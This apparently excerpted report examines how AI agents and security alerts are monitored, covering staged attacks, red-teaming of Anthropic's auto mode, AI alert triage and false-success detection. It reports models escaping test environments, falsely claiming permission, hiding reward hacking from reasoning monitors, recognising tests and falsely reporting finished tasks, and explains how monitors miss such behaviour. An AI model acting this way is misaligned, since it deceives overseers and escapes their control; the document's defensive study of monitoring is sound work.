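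### The limits of rerunning

The invented results in a rerun may differ from what a real system would return, and the model might detect the difference. The model also starts with a transcript of its own earlier actions, so it may continue in the same direction simply because it has already begun. This makes a rerun a poor test of whether the model would have taken that direction in the first place.

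The grader can also make mistakes. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict will probably be too strict in both. A rerun shows only what influences the model at one point in one transcript. A company needs random samples to measure how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

Asking the model why it acted is quicker but less reliable. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission, but every time Anthropic asked who had given permission, it admitted that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise.

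A company can use a similar method to find out why a monitor missed something. One of Anthropic's offline monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic reran the monitor without that reasoning, it flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning would not work in every case. In the internal research model's case, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

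## Testing monitors with staged attacks

A team can stage attacks on itself to find weaknesses before they cause harm, whereas rerunning a transcript can explain a miss the team already knows about. The team imitates a harmful action, checks whether this raised an alert and whether anyone acted on the alert, fixes whatever failed, and tests again. Because the team knows what it staged, every case is correctly labelled.

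### Where staged attacks get lost

Suppose a SOC stages 50 attacks and follows each one through the whole process:

| Stage | Attacks that got this far | Repair for those lost here |
|---|---|---|
| The red team carried out the attack | 50 | |
| The attack left a record | 45 | Collect the missing logs |
| The record raised an alert | 30 | Write or correct a rule |
| An analyst escalated the alert | 18 | Make the alert clearer or train the analysts |
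| The team stopped the attack in time | 12 | Speed up the response |

The SOC stopped only 24% of the attacks, but that figure alone doesn't show which stage to improve. If better rules raised alerts for 40 attacks and the later stages worked as well as before, the SOC would stop 16. If analysts instead escalated 90% of the true alerts, up from 60%, it would stop 18.

A test that checks only whether the monitor raises an alert can miss the biggest problem, which may be that nobody acts on it. Target's security software raised correct alerts during the 2013 breach and would have passed such a test, but the company didn't act on them in time to stop the theft.

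### Joint exercises and automated attacks

In a traditional red-team exercise, most of the defenders don't know that an attack is coming. This tests the whole process, including whether a busy analyst notices the alert. But the red team may use only a few routes into the network, and the defenders may not learn what they missed until the final report.

In a joint exercise, often called purple teaming, the red team announces each step and the defenders look for it immediately. If there is no alert, the defenders check whether the step left a record, write a rule and ask the red team to repeat the step. They can work through many techniques this way and fill in the blank or doubtful cells of a coverage map. Because everyone expects the attack, the exercise shows little about how analysts behave on an ordinary day.

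Software can also run harmless imitations of known attacks on a schedule, which is a good way to notice that a monitor has stopped working. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for 11 months. Sending each platform one test request a day that the classifiers should block would have revealed the fault on the first day.

Automated tests are weaker evidence of whether a SOC can detect new attacks. A rule may also come to detect the testing software instead of the attack, perhaps by a file name that only the software uses. The SOC's test results would then improve without the SOC becoming any safer.

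Some experimental evidence suggests that staged attacks can measure a SOC's performance. *SAIBERSOC* had 124 students act as analysts and inserted simulated attacks into the activity they were watching. The results distinguished a well-configured SOC from a slightly worse one. The experiment did not test whether SOCs that run such exercises suffer fewer real break-ins.

Staged attacks also add to the alert queue. At the supercomputing centre, hired testers set off 2.7 million alerts. Analysts who know about the tests may start to dismiss real attacks as exercises. A SOC can reduce this risk by having someone outside the triage team keep the list of tests, and by requiring analysts to check with that person before closing an alert as a test.

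### False weapons in airport baggage

Airports continuously test their baggage screeners with fake threats. X-ray machines add pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the images of some passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. The screener has to report the weapon, and then learns that it was fake. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) cites research showing that the technique makes screeners more attentive and better at finding threats.

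The false images make weapons seem less rare, give screeners feedback that real bags almost never provide, and measure screeners' performance. At many airports, EU rules bar screeners who find too few of the false weapons from working until they have retrained and passed a test.

Such measurements depend on the images looking real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from one European airport. About a third of the images looked wrong. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object, and others were somewhere no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Such flaws affected 65% of images where the weapon was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it was in a bag.

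Screeners at this airport found 88% of the false weapons. If they found all of those in the unrealistic images, they found only about 82% of the others. Screeners could also learn to look for signs of a false image instead of signs of a weapon, which would make the test harmful as well as inaccurate.

### Planted cases for alert reviewers

A company could plant harmful transcripts among the alerts its reviewers read. A reviewer who reads 40 alerts a day, two of them planted, would see 40 planted cases in 20 working days. If they caught 32, their estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%. This is precise enough to identify a serious problem, but not to rank colleagues whose scores differ by 10 percentage points.

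Planted cases might also help reviewers find rare harm, as short bursts of frequent targets did in the experiment mentioned earlier. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how people in that experiment searched 1,000 simulated baggage images, 2% of which contained a target. The experimenters inserted 10 short blocks in which half of the images had a target, and gave feedback only in those blocks. People then did as well on the rare targets as on the common ones.

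They also raised more false alarms, perhaps because they had simply become more willing to report a target. In later studies of baggage screeners and of specialists looking for cervical cancer, the same method also made people better at telling targets from harmless images.

Chen and Howe's own results were less encouraging. They compared two ways of using the same amount of staff time to search for artificial tumours:

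- Two people examined every image, and a third settled disagreements.
- One person examined each image, along with many extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

With the extra images, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not convincingly improve. The experiments were small, with only 13 people in each searching under the second method. For AI agents, the trade-off might still be worthwhile when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as long as the next tier has time to review the extra cases.

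Planted cases need to resemble the harm that reviewers are looking for. In another of Wolfe's experiments, adding a common water bottle did not help people find a rare gun, but adding a common tool helped them find a rare tool. Planting only examples of deleted files may therefore do little to help reviewers notice stolen data. The benefit of a short burst of planted cases also fades after a few dozen images, so spreading the cases throughout the day would be better.

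*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, and feedback after every answer made them more reluctant still. Most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, which reinforces the expectation that none will appear. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated, but it seems sensible to give immediate feedback on planted cases and not on every harmless alert.

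### How fraudsters test banks

Criminals run the same loop against banks. Thieves who buy stolen card numbers don't know which still work, so they try small payments to see which ones the banks approve. They also learn something about the bank's rules from each reply, then change tactics and try again.

The thief learns the result of a test payment in seconds, while the bank may wait weeks for a dispute, and the payment may be too small for the cardholder to notice.

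Banks can watch for many small payments to one shop, limit repeated attempts, and avoid explaining exactly why they refused a payment. AI companies have a harder choice about explanations, because the reason auto mode gives after a block helps an honest agent but could also help someone misusing the agent find a way around the block.

As criminals change tactics, a fraud detector that isn't updated catches less. Suppose it catches 80% of familiar fraud but only 30% of new kinds, and new kinds replace a tenth of the remaining familiar fraud each month. Its detection rate would fall to about 57% after six months and 44% after a year.

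If the bank kept testing the detector on last year's fraud, however, the result would stay at 80%. Old cases help a team check that a repair hasn't broken something, but the team also needs new attacks to find out whether its detector is out of date. With AI agents, a model update can make a detector out of date, just as a change of tactics can.

### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

Apollo Research's test of auto mode, described earlier, followed a similar loop. The artificial attacks came from three datasets covering broad failures, data leaks and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and suggested fixes, and held out a separate set for the second test.

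The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but that alone doesn't show that the classifier got better at recognising new attacks. If the two sets were the same size and the classifier initially missed 12% of each, Anthropic could have cut the combined miss rate to 6% just by teaching the classifier to recognise every attack in the set it had seen, with no improvement on the other set.

The result on the held-out set therefore matters more. Anthropic reports that on this set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12 of every 100 attacks, it would now catch about six of those 12 and miss about two of the other 88.

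That was a net gain, but the same changes could make a better monitor worse. If a monitor missed only 2% of attacks, catching half of those would add one catch per 100 attacks, while losing 2% of its earlier catches would remove almost two. At these rates, the repairs help only if the monitor originally missed more than about 4% of attacks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a false-positive rate for the repaired classifier, so it is unclear whether it also wrongly blocked more actions.

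A held-out set also has limits. The same red team made both sets, so a different team might find weaknesses that neither set covers. Once a developer uses the held-out results to make more repairs, that set is no longer a fair test, and the red team needs to create another.

Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% miss rate is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. In normal work, a larger share of the harm may come from vague requests and honest mistakes. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of obvious attacks and 25% of actions that go slightly beyond a vague request. If 90% of the test cases are obvious attacks and the rest are actions of the second kind, it misses 7% overall. If obvious attacks make up only 40% of the harmful actions in normal work, it misses 17%.

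Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes questions that make a miss hard to define, such as when a monitor should step in. If an agent writes a dangerous change to a program, the monitor could block the edit or wait until the agent tries to run or publish it. Blocking early interrupts more harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent the harm. A monitor that waits will score worse on a test that counts the unblocked edit as a miss than on one that checks only whether the monitor stops the change from being run or published.

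Other questions are what counts as permission from the user, where data may safely go, and how much context the monitor should see. More context can help a monitor understand an action, but it also costs more, takes longer to process, and creates another way for hostile instructions to reach the monitor.

Apollo plans to repeat such tests when a company releases a new version of its monitor or when the company's AI models become riskier. This makes sense, but Apollo has a commercial interest in this work because it sells its own monitoring software and is looking for companies to test.

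Trajectory Labs' prompt injection test also used attacks that Anthropic had not seen. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve by studying the current system and adapting to it.

Staged attacks can test containment as well as monitors. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have a model try to escape from its test environment before the real test begins. The model has no internet access, works under close human supervision, and has instructions to stop and report if it escapes. Evaluators should also confirm that the test's main task can be completed, because agents are more likely to exceed their limits when it can't.

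### Training an agent against its monitor

Unlike a bank, which can't retrain a thief, an AI developer can retrain an agent that misbehaves, and so could remove the cause of the harm as well as detect it. But if training punishes only the misbehaviour that a monitor notices, the agent may learn to hide it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. A training run had applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

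The decrease of 61% refers to how often words related to cheating appeared, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
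| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have suggested a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more and hiding four times as many shortcuts.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a comparison from Google's report. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about cheating in the affected run. That run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released, so the effect in a full-sized run could be larger or smaller. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

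OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* describes using one AI model to read another's reasoning and look for reward hacking. This worked much better than watching only the agent's actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. Applying a small amount of pressure from the monitor during training also produced more capable and better-behaved agents.

But models that were rewarded for cheating and penalised for openly reasoning about it learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed, according to the blog post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*. The early improvement makes this risky, because a developer who tried a little of this training could reasonably conclude that it worked and then use much more of it.

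Developers can also put this pressure on a model unintentionally. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that it had accidentally used the model's reasoning to calculate rewards in some training runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after that. Anthropic has since added technical safeguards, but the effect on those models' openness is unclear.

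### Using what a monitor finds

Developers don't have to ignore what monitors find during training. A flag can show that a task is faulty, such as when an agent can pass a programming test by changing the test. The developer can repair the task so that this no longer earns a reward. That differs from punishing the agent for getting caught:

| What the developer does | Cheating that the monitor catches | Cheating that the monitor misses |
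|---|---|---|
| Penalises flagged runs | Lowers the reward | Still earns the full reward |
| Leaves flagged runs out of training | Has no effect on the model | Still earns the full reward |
| Repairs the task | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |

Leaving out flagged runs is gentler than penalising them, but the model still learns from successful cheating that the monitor missed, so hidden cheating could gradually become more common. Only the repair removes the reward for both flagged and missed cheating.

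Repairs are slower because someone has to understand each fault. Anthropic fixed the environments it flagged in April before reinstating them, but where its reviewers wrongly dismissed a flag, the reward for cheating remained.

For some risks, a developer may need a monitor that acts during training. Anthropic built an escape classifier for this purpose and adjusted it so that models would not have an incentive to evade it. Anthropic paused its high-risk training environments while it built the classifier. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained paused until people could review them by hand. Using a monitor that acts during training seems a reasonable compromise here, since letting an escape continue could harm outsiders, but the developer should still check whether the model is learning to avoid the classifier.

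One way to check whether an agent is hiding its behaviour from a monitor is to keep a second monitor out of training, like Apollo's held-out attacks. If the first monitor starts raising far fewer flags but the second doesn't, the agent has probably learned to evade the first. The second monitor should use different evidence from the first. At Google, the solutions showed that cheating was increasing while the reasoning suggested the opposite.

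Even a monitor that never affects rewards can influence which model a company releases. If the company trains 10 versions and releases the one with the fewest flags, that version may be the best behaved or the best at hiding its misbehaviour. Choosing between 10 versions creates much less pressure to hide misbehaviour than penalising flags throughout training, but a company that does this repeatedly should look for the same warning signs.

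Models can also conceal cheating without any penalty from a monitor. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that trained openly available models with a common method that discourages a model from changing too much. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Perhaps the method preserved their original style of reasoning even as their behaviour changed.

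Training can make models more open as well. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights july 25* summarises research in which models learned to admit reward hacking in their reasoning, which reduced undetected cases from 88% to 6%. This doesn't stop the cheating, but it makes it easier for a monitor to detect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If the method works for concealment, developers could identify the pressures that encourage it before it becomes widespread.

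### Agents that recognise tests

Screeners sometimes recognise a fake weapon as a test, and an agent may also recognise when it is being tested. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Apollo researcher Bronson Schoen discusses transcripts in which models reason about how they will be graded. A model that does this could behave well only when it expects to be checked.

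Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of its real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in only 1% of the tests, and the company will underestimate the problem by a factor of five. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in that 1% estimate but would not correct the underestimate.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and believe that real systems are part of a test. It may then do things it would otherwise avoid, as may have happened in Anthropic's break-ins. Telling agents that everything is a simulation could therefore make them more dangerous if the simulation turns out to be connected to the internet. Anthropic now recommends telling agents what they may access instead of assuring them about what they can reach.

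Apollo avoided part of this problem by inserting attacks into existing transcripts, so no agent could recognise the test and behave better. But the classifier is an AI model too, and an inserted action may not fit the work around it. The classifier might then catch the attack because it looks out of place, and do worse on a real one.

A company can test for this by mixing altered transcripts with real cases of misbehaviour and asking people, or another model, to pick out the altered ones. If this is easy, the test cases need more work. The company can also build cases from its own past incidents, where the harmful action arose naturally from the task.

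## Using AI to investigate alerts and to watch other AI

SOCs have begun to give AI agents much of their Tier 1 work because the agents don't get tired after 100 alerts and can both read and search logs. AI companies also use models to monitor other models. In both jobs, the most serious mistake is dismissing real harm.

### One investigation, step by step

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes an AI agent built for a university SOC. In one real case, an alert warned that a computer had contacted an address linked to a backdoor, which lets an attacker control a machine secretly. The agent took these steps:

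1. It searched the SIEM for traffic between the two addresses.
2. It looked up the outside address on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security products. Of 95 products, 17 rated the domain name as malicious.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the computer's internal address.
4. It matched that address to a device, and the device to its owner.
5. It reported that the computer was probably compromised, listed the evidence and recommended isolating the machine.

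An analyst then checks the report and can tell the agent to look further. Some systems also compare the alert with past cases from the same rule before giving a verdict. Others let the agent close an alert without an analyst.

Two researchers working as entry-level analysts handled eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent. They report that using the agent saved about 40% of the time. But the second attempt at a ticket was easier because the researcher already knew the case, so the measured saving depends partly on which method came first.

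| | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average for first attempts | 15.9 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| Average for second attempts | 10.4 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

The first attempts alone show a similar saving of 37%, though that figure comes from comparing four tickets with four different ones. Eight tickets are too few to show how often the agent would miss an attack.

### Investigations that end too early

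Tsegai and colleagues directly measured how many attack alerts a model missed. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, the 1,247 alerts from the simulated company network described earlier, of which 225 came from an attack. The model could search the network's logs before closing each alert or passing it on. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the investigation. The best missed 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%.

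Many of the misses followed empty searches. With one method, the model closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches had returned no records, compared with 30% when at least one search had found something. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the agent searched the wrong machine or hour. Across all five methods, closing an alert after finding no records was correct 937 times and missed an attack 211 times. Being right 82% of the time could easily make this look like a good habit.

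Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. Extra computing didn't help either, as the best method used about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per alert and the worst used 33,000.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third makes the decision, and it needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. If important evidence is missing, it orders another round of searches. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3%.

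That result is promising but probably overstates how well AIDA works, because the researchers tested it on the same alerts that had revealed the problems it was meant to fix. In addition, almost all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, also found that several specialised agents did better than one. Their system reduced the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. It used almost six times as many tokens as a single agent with the same tools and took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds.

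### What overall accuracy hides

Like Axelsson's broken detector, an AI system can be right about most alerts just by closing all of them. The table compares the accuracy (the share of correct decisions) of four ways of handling the 1,247 alerts.

| Method | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts passed on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close every alert | 225 | 0 | 82% |
| Best of the five simple AI methods | 91 | 1 | 93% |
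| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 98% |
| Pass on every alert from two web-server rules | 5 | 0 | 99.6% |

The second method scored 93% but missed two in every five attack alerts. A company should therefore ask what share of attack alerts an AI system closed and how many harmless alerts it passed on.

The method in the last row uses no AI. Two rules about web-server errors raised 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Nobody could have known before the attack that these rules would work so well, and they would be useless against a different attack. But the result shows how easy a single test scenario can be, so a study of AI triage should include a simple rule for comparison.

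### Limiting what the AI may close

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested AI triage on a simulated network modelled on Google's. When AI models reviewed every alert, they removed about 90% of the false alarms. They also closed all the alerts for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue.

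Canale then added a fixed rule that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. The AI could close any other alert only if it reported at least 90% confidence. The detection stage, which Canale had also improved, found 127 attacks, 102 of which reached analysts whatever the AI decided. The AI, Google's Gemini 4, reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the other 25 attacks. In three new simulations, it missed four of 23.

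The quality of the alerts mattered more than this rule. In one simulation, the same AI kept 37% of all attacks when it received alerts grouped by user or machine, and 67% when a better detection stage also linked related users and machines. It let through the same number of false alarms in both cases.

These figures come from one researcher's simulation, which had about 49 attacks a day among 200 people. With so many attacks, the simulation is a poor guide to the daily workload in a normal company. The system detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

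### Learning from analysts' past decisions

An AI system can also learn to triage alerts from analysts' past actions. AACT (Automated Alert Classification and Triage) does this, closing alerts that look harmless and moving critical ones up the queue. Wei and colleagues write that AACT and similar systems have reportedly made workloads much lower with few misses, but warn that such systems can fail on new patterns and need a lot of well-maintained historical data.

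Analysts' past decisions may also be wrong. Suppose they closed 48 of a rule's last 50 alerts as false alarms, but three of the 48 were real attacks. A system that learns from these decisions to close the rule's alerts will repeat the mistakes. If the company grades the system against the analysts' decisions, it will count each repeated mistake as correct. The new closures then become part of the rule's history and make closing the next alert look even safer.

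Elastic, which sells security software, reports that its own SOC raised the accuracy of AI verdicts from 60% to 92% without changing models. The SOC gave its AI agents more context: written instructions for each detection rule, staff records showing whether someone is new or about to leave, and the reasons analysts gave for closing that rule's cases over the past 30 days.

Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the reason the analyst selects when closing the case. This measures agreement with analysts, not whether there was an attack. One agent is instructed to treat the analysts' past choices as the truth.

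Analysts can also see the AI's verdict before they decide, and they can accept it and close the case with one click on a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct". Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases, and analysts accept all of its right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. They would then agree with the AI in 92% of cases.

When the AI was 60% accurate, Elastic's analysts had stopped reading its summaries, so their decisions were probably more independent of the AI than their later ones. Some of the later rise in accuracy could come from analysts trusting the AI more. The extra context very likely helped too, because it included facts an analyst would want to know.

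Elastic has since decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own. A company that does this could give a random sample of cases to analysts who can't see the AI's verdict. It should also correct old labels whenever a later review finds that a closed case was an attack.

Even correct labels can teach a system to close too much. Canale trained a small model on simulated alerts with these rewards:

| | Close the alert | Pass it on |
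|---|---|---|
| **False alarm** | +1 | 0 |
| **Attack** | −1 | +0.5 |

If p is the chance of an attack, closing the alert gives an average reward of 1 − 2p and passing it on gives 0.5p. Closing therefore gives the higher average reward whenever p is below 40%, a far higher threshold than most SOCs would accept. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six separate runs. Canale suspects that the rewards caused the increase but could not confirm it.

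### Agents that falsely report success

AI monitors of agents face a similar problem, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong. For example, a customer-service agent may tell a customer it has processed a refund when the database has no record of one. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. In 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions, agents failed 1,730 times and wrongly claimed success in 616 of those failures.

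Advani compared two kinds of monitor. One was a detector, a small statistical model trained on labelled sessions to recognise words and phrases that tend to accompany false success. The other was an AI judge, a general AI model that read the session and decided whether the agent had completed the task. If people could review 10% of sessions, the ones chosen by the detector would include 72% of the false successes, compared with only 13% for the best of five AI judges.

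The two tests differed in difficulty. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the detector's test sessions were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half of the sessions are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of all sessions can find only about a fifth of them.

The detector still performs much better than the judge after a rough correction. At the judge's observed error rates, it would have found about 15% of the false successes in the detector's sessions, and about one in nine of its flags would have been correct, compared with one in two for the detector.

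The judges seem to have treated confident wording as evidence of success. They were more likely to rate a task as finished if the agent's last message used words such as "successfully", whether or not the agent had finished it. Giving the judges the full task specification made little difference.

In a second set of tests, where agents used personal apps and ended without a written message, the judges tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success. A trained detector learned a better clue, which was that agents had often not done the job if they only looked up data without changing anything.

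On new tasks, the cheap detector ranked a false success above a genuine one 83% of the time. This fell to between 66% and 70%, depending on the version, when Advani trained it on airline sessions and tested it on shop sessions, or the reverse. Another 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind brought one version back to about 80%, so a company would need fresh labels for each new kind of work. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

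False success made up 45% of failures in the airline sessions and 48% in the shop sessions, but only 3% in the telephone-support sessions, where the simulated customer could check the result. Only one setting allowed this check, so something else could explain the difference. Checking the result directly is still an obvious precaution. If an agent claims to have issued a refund, a simple rule can check the payment records for it.

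### Which monitors would have caught the break-ins

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the transcripts of three of the break-ins described earlier. The table shows the share of each model's actions that a monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that stop customers from hacking | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
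| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, but no figure published |

The offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Auto mode, which never sees an agent's reasoning, flagged two-thirds of them.

But auto mode mostly failed on the internal research model. Anthropic thinks this is because the attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. The offline monitor caught this attack from the model's written reasoning, so each monitor would have missed one incident that the other caught.

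The hacking classifiers would have stopped all three models before they reached the internet. They would also have stopped legitimate hacking tests, because the instructions alone trigger them, so Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in these tests.

Anthropic's new blocking monitors, built to catch escapes from test environments, also reliably caught all of this behaviour. But Anthropic announced them after the incidents, when it already knew what had happened, so the result is limited evidence that they would catch future incidents, which may look different.

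In a few reruns, Anthropic also checked what the models did after auto mode blocked them. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

A company that runs AI agents can often read an agent's written plan before it acts, which can reveal that a harmless-looking step is part of something harmful. Security and fraud teams have no other evidence quite like this. A SOC, for example, can see what an intruder did but has to guess why.

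A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can inherit the agent's mistakes. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main evidence. The reasoning may also leave things out, especially if training has taught the model to conceal them.

The monitor and the agent may also have the same blind spots. Anthropic's offline monitor is a Claude model. Many of Claude's training tasks are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this makes its models too ready to assume they are in one. A Claude monitor could have the same tendency.

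However, one of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the surrounding text was a large part of the problem. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the incident, without the preceding text. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack.

This fits Tsegai and colleagues' finding that their AI did badly when it reviewed a decision with its own earlier reasoning in view, but a separate agent that saw only the verdict and the evidence was useful. Giving a monitor different evidence may therefore help more than changing the model, though a company can do both.

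Reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

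One reason is that models can now do more without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and it did so without written working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

Recent models are also better at keeping specified things out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though this remains difficult over very long texts. The tests don't show how often models do this in normal use. In simulations where a monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models also got past it more often than earlier models did. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

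### Combining different kinds of evidence

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. Each kind of evidence has different weaknesses:

| Evidence | What it is good for | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | Showing a plan or a purpose | It may be wrong or incomplete | An AI model has to read a lot of text |
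| The agent's actions | Judging what it did without its excuses | A harmful action may look normal | An AI model has to check each action |
| Patterns learned from labelled cases | Sorting huge numbers of sessions quickly | It may fail on a new kind of work | People have to label new cases |
| Plain rules | Enforcing a clear limit | They cover only what somebody anticipated | Staff have to maintain exceptions |
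| Network and system logs | Showing what reached other machines | They rarely show why | The company has to store them and match them to tasks |

A company could run an AI monitor twice, once with access to the agent's reasoning and once without, and raise an alert if either run flags something. In Anthropic's test, this would probably have caught all three incidents. But it would double the cost and add false alarms.

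The study by Tsegai and colleagues illustrates the trade-off between catching attacks and passing on harmless alerts. The best of the five simple methods caught 134 of the 225 attack alerts and passed on one harmless alert. Passing on every alert that any of the five flagged would have caught 199 attack alerts but included 143 harmless ones. A majority vote isn't a good substitute. One of the five methods took the majority verdict from three investigations of each alert, and it missed 54% of the attack alerts.

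AI checks are also expensive in large numbers. In Canale's test, each call to an AI model cost between $0.0008 and $0.009. At those prices, checking all 10 million daily actions of the fleet described earlier would cost between $8,000 and $90,000 a day. A cheap detector that sent the AI only 10% of them would reduce this to between $800 and $9,000. But the AI would never check harmful actions that the detector missed, so the company should also have it check a random sample of the actions the detector didn't send.

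Plain rules work best where the limit is simple. All of Anthropic's break-ins happened in test environments that were supposed to have no internet access. A rule that raised an alert for any connection to a public address would have fired as soon as a model got out, even if the model was acting as though it were still inside the test. Blocking such connections would have been better. Both controls have to run outside the test environments and cover all of them. Otherwise, the configuration error that gives a model internet access could also disable the control.

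AISI discovered one case of cheating in its own tests because of an ordinary security alert. It had accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the model kept trying to cheat. The model set off the alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt did no damage. AISI also uses an AI monitor to look for cheating, but it treats the monitor's counts as minimum figures because the monitor can miss cases.

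In August 2026, AISI reported a more serious incident in which agents with internet access had acted against real people during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they run. It resumed most testing around the start of October, so introducing stronger controls delayed its riskiest tests by several weeks.

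Most agents need the internet to do their work, so a rule against all outside connections would fire constantly. The company would have to keep an up-to-date list of the sites each agent may use. Even then, a log might show only that an agent sent 40 megabytes to an approved storage service. A reviewer would still have to read the transcript to find out whether that was a backup or a leak.
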